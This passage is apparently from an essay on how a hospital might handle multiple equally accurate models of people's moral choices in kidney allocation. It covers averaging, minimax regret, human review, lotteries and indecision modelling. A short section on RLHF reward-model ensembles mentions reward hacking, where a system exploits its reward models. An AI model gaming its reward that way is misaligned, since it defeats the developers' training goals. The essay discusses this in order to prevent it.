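Rudin and colleagues see such ties as an opportunity, because an organisation can choose among equally accurate models for some other quality. It can search a complete list of good decision trees for those that are easy to read, that treat two groups alike, or in which an extra year of life never counts against a patient. Experts can reject trees with flaws they recognise, without waiting for someone to fit a new model after each complaint. If the list includes a fairer tree, the organisation can't excuse an unfair one by claiming that accuracy required it.

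This argument is strongest when the model only has to predict something, such as loan defaults. When the model has to represent someone's values, a hospital that prefers Model G to Model Y because Model G ignores age is making its own moral choice. That choice may be good, but the person's data don't support it. Choosing the simplest model instead may leave out the thresholds that half of the people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews described.

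### Averaging and reconciling

Averaging the models' predictions avoids relying on a single model, but it doesn't help much with Models G and Y. In a conflict case, Model G assigns a probability of 0.90 to the patient with more years to gain, and Model Y assigns that patient 0.116. The average is 0.508, so the averaged model always chooses the same patient as Model G in these cases, even though Model G's prediction is only slightly further from 0.5 than Model Y's. The result also depends on how many models on the list use each reason. If nine of ten models are trees that differ only in the age at which they divide patients, the average will usually favor the younger patient.

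Zilberstein and colleagues averaged across people instead of models. They used the average weights to score the resulting heart allocation policy, which achieved 95% of what a planner who knew the future could have achieved, compared with 66% for current US policy. Averaging can therefore produce a usable goal. But because they used the same weights to set the goal and to score the policy, the result can't show that the weights were a good compromise.

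*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes a way to edit the models' predictions until they agree. The method takes the two models that disagree most and finds the held-back cases where one gives a much higher probability than the other. It then corrects whichever model predicted those cases worse, moving its predictions towards the real outcomes and the average of all the models. It makes the same correction to new cases where the two models differ in the same way. After many rounds, researchers can train one readable model to imitate the result. In the paper's experiments, the method often removed nearly all the disagreement with little effect on accuracy.

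With enough held-back choices, the method would find cases where G and Y conflict and correct Model Y. In an exact tie, it would change nothing. An optional step replaces a recorded answer when the good models confidently predict a different one. That makes sense if the answer was a slip, but it could erase a sincere exception that every model on the list is too simple to represent.

### Guarding against the worst case

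A more cautious rule is to choose the option that is least bad under the worst surviving model. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare two versions. Maximin takes the lowest value each option has under any model, and picks the option for which this is highest. Minimax regret uses the amount by which an option x falls short under a model m:

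regret(x, m) = (highest value of any option under m) − (value of x under m).

It takes each option's largest regret under any model, and picks the option for which this is smallest. Suppose a hospital is comparing two policies:

| Policy | Value under Model 1 | Value under Model 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Maximin picks A because Model 1 gives both policies low values, so Model 2 has no influence. Minimax regret picks B, which falls short of the better policy by at most 1 whichever model is right. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because maximin tends to be too conservative.

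Minimax regret also suits values inferred from choices better than maximin does, because choices don't reveal the constant in a reward function. Adding 6 to both values under Model 1 would change no predicted choice, but maximin would switch to B. The regrets would stay the same because the constant cancels, but the scale still matters. If the hospital multiplied Model 1's values by ten, B's largest regret would be 10, and minimax regret would switch to A. The hospital therefore has to decide how a point under one model compares with a point under the other.

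Neither rule takes into account how likely each model is, so a single very unlikely model can determine the decision. If the list contains a reward function and its exact reverse, minimax regret leads to a policy halfway between the best and the worst.

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a system on several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced: use the average score, use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average to penalise disagreement. Models L and S can illustrate these rules. A patient with six dependents scores 2.4 under Model L and 0.8 under Model S, and a patient with two dependents scores 0.8 under both.

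| Rule | Six dependents | Two dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average minus the variance | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Average minus twice the variance | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Under the last rule, the patient with six dependents loses, even though neither model ranks that patient lower. Such a penalty may be useful for stopping a chatbot from exploiting strange answers, but in a hospital it would disadvantage patients for being unusual.

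*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that using the lowest score from a set of reward models prevents a system from exploiting them as long as at least one doesn't overestimate the true reward. The set may not include such a model. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious rules can still help substantially, especially when the training labels are noisy.

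### Handing the conflict cases to people

A hospital can also let the system decide only when the models agree and refer the other cases to people. With Models G and Y, people would decide 20 of every 1,000 cases if the patients resembled those in the data. If conflict cases made up 30% of a new population, people would decide 300. At half an hour per case, their work would rise from 10 hours to 150. The hospital would at least see from the rise that its patients had changed, which it might not notice with a single model.

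Lockfisch and colleagues tested this approach with groups of two, five or ten networks that answered only when unanimous. The groups were generally more accurate on the cases they answered, and different groups contradicted each other less often, but they left more cases unanswered. On chest X-rays, the networks were sometimes unanimously wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also warns that high agreement, however it is measured, does not guarantee a correct answer. If the person in the kidney example really decided by dependents, and these were unrelated to age and years gained, G and Y would still agree on 98% of pairs. They would be wrong about half of those pairs, and nobody would review them because the models agreed.

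Adding more models doesn't necessarily make unanimity more meaningful. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on the same data in a different order typically formed large Rashomon sets but tended to agree on individual cases. Networks with different starting weights formed smaller sets but disagreed more. If people review only the cases on which models disagree, they could therefore see fewer cases with fifty near copies than with two models built on different reasons.

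The choice of reviewer also matters. A doctor may not share the values of the people whose choices the researchers modelled, and could settle the cases where the two models conflict by a rule that neither model represents.

### When places are limited

Hospitals often have to fill a fixed number of places. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benefits of having many good models may not appear in such cases. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if the aim is only to choose qualified people. Near-best models may produce only a small, unrepresentative sample of these selections.

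Jain and colleagues tested this with data that closely mirror a large hospital's patient records. They simulated a care programme for people who would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. In one version, 32% of 1,000 patients qualified, but there were places for only 25%. They generated at least about a thousand near-best models in each of four ways, such as resampling the training data or using different features. The places went to each model's highest-scoring patients, about 87% of whom qualified.

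Between 15% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model, depending on how the researchers generated the models. If the hospital had drawn at random from all selections with the same share of qualified patients, each qualified patient would have had about a 68% chance of being selected. Even in the models' least discriminatory selections, the Black patients had at least 12% more chronic illnesses than the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. An equally good selection could have avoided this. Averaging the models also favoured older patients more than a random draw would have.

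The comparison relies on hindsight, because a hospital doesn't know in advance who will qualify, so it can't choose randomly among the equally good selections. Jain and colleagues use these selections as a benchmark for what better information could achieve. They suggest collecting that information and also using lotteries in which higher-scoring patients have better chances. In their simulations, the success rates of a model's top selection and its 10,000th best differed by no more than one percentage point. But selections ranked so closely probably differ in only a few patients, so this result doesn't show that a broader lottery would be nearly as successful.

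The case study used models of illness, but moral choice models can have the same problem. An older patient with few years to gain would rank near the bottom under both Model G and Model Y. Choosing between the models, even at random, would not help that patient.

### What the public prefers

Lotteries are also unpopular. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 online workers in the United States. They explained that two equally good models can disagree, and asked each participant to consider one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours or awarding airline upgrades. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of handling disagreements. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, but a random outcome in only 27.9% of those that offered it. They generally disliked ignoring the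 disagreement by keeping the original model, but were fairly comfortable with training a more complex one.

Learning about the disagreement didn't change how fair participants thought the system was overall. They rated its outcomes slightly lower but thought using it was slightly more appropriate. So they seem to have objected more to some ways of dealing with rival models than to the existence of those models.

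In three of the four high-stakes tasks, over 80% of participants had suggested a human in their own words before they saw the options, so the options don't seem to have caused the preference. The survey doesn't show why participants preferred a human, but they may have expected an expert to be more accurate or more willing to hear an appeal. The options carried at most a small extra cost, so participants didn't have to weigh a human decision against the delays that 300 reviews per 1,000 cases might cause. Meyer and colleagues suggest using better models to reduce disagreement and leaving the remaining cases to people.

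### Letting people be undecided

People may dislike a random decision by a system but still choose one themselves. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient. The other could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 30% of answers.

An analyst might ignore the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient, but neither method reproduces the results when participants had to choose a patient. The less popular patient in each pair received 16.6% of those forced choices. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient received 11.3% of the votes if the flips are ignored and 22.7% if they are split evenly.

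Forcing a choice can also exaggerate small differences. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most flipped a coin if they could. A system fitted to the forced choices would nearly always turn down the patient who had one more drink a week.

McElfresh and colleagues built five models of indecision. Each gives a score S to the three possible answers (A, B and the coin), and the probability of an answer is e^S for that answer divided by the sum of e^S for all three. Write u_A and u_B for the patients' values, which are weighted sums of their features, and λ for a threshold. Two of the models are:

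- Too close to call: S_A = u_A − u_B, S_B = u_B − u_A, S_coin = λ.
- Both deserving: S_A = u_A, S_B = u_B, S_coin = 2 × (the smaller of u_A and u_B) − λ.

In the other three, people are undecided when neither patient is appealing enough, when neither is better in every respect, or, less intuitively, when the patients' values are very different.

Suppose λ is 1. If both patients have a value of 2, both models listed above predict a coin flip 58% of the time. If both have a value of −2, the too-close model still predicts 58%, but the both-deserving model predicts only 2%.

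In a second study, 106 people flipped a coin at least once in 40 questions. A neural network fitted best for 30 people, the too-close model for 29 and the both-deserving model for 22. The median log loss on held-back answers was 0.85 for the too-close model, 0.83 for the both-deserving model and 1.15 for the network. Allowing indecision therefore creates another near tie, between two explanations of why people are undecided. The reason affects what a hospital should do. If the patients are too close to call, either choice respects the person's values. If both seem deserving, the person may not want to be responsible for turning one away and might prefer that someone else decide.

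Language models rarely choose the coin. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to several models from 2024 and 2025. All of them were undecided much less often than people, even when the researchers replaced the coin with an explicit reason, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". Newer models may behave differently.

The researchers also trained four open models on 3,960 human answers from McElfresh and colleagues' study. The models then flipped coins more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the participant had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the participants' own flips. They could hardly have matched every flip, because the prompts described the patients but not the participant, and some people flip coins much more readily than others. Still, a hospital couldn't rely on models like these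 to recognise which cases to hand over.

### The same outcome for different reasons

If people review only the cases where G and Y favour different patients, nobody reviews the models' different explanations in the other 98% of pairs. Agreement on the patient is enough to decide who should get this kidney, but not to tell a patient what would have changed the decision. Ganesh and colleagues note that a change that would reverse one model's decision often doesn't reverse another's. A patient told that they needed more years of life to gain might work hard to improve their health, which would make no difference under Model Y.

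Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. A hospital can partly meet this objection by choosing one model and publishing it. The explanations would accurately describe how the system decides, but might not describe the reasons of the people whose choices are in the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes tests of whether an explanation is faithful, but these compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, so they can't detect whether it misrepresents people's reasons.

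Dreier holds that moral theories with the same verdicts don't really differ. That view wouldn't help the hospital, because G and Y sometimes give different verdicts.

When both models favour the same patient, the hospital could tell the other patient that the chosen one was younger and would gain more years, and that it doesn't know which of these matters to the people it serves. This explanation is less satisfying than a single reason, but it is honest. A patient who thinks age is an unfair basis for the decision could then object, and the hospital would have to decide whether to rule age out, even if the people it serves do favour the young.
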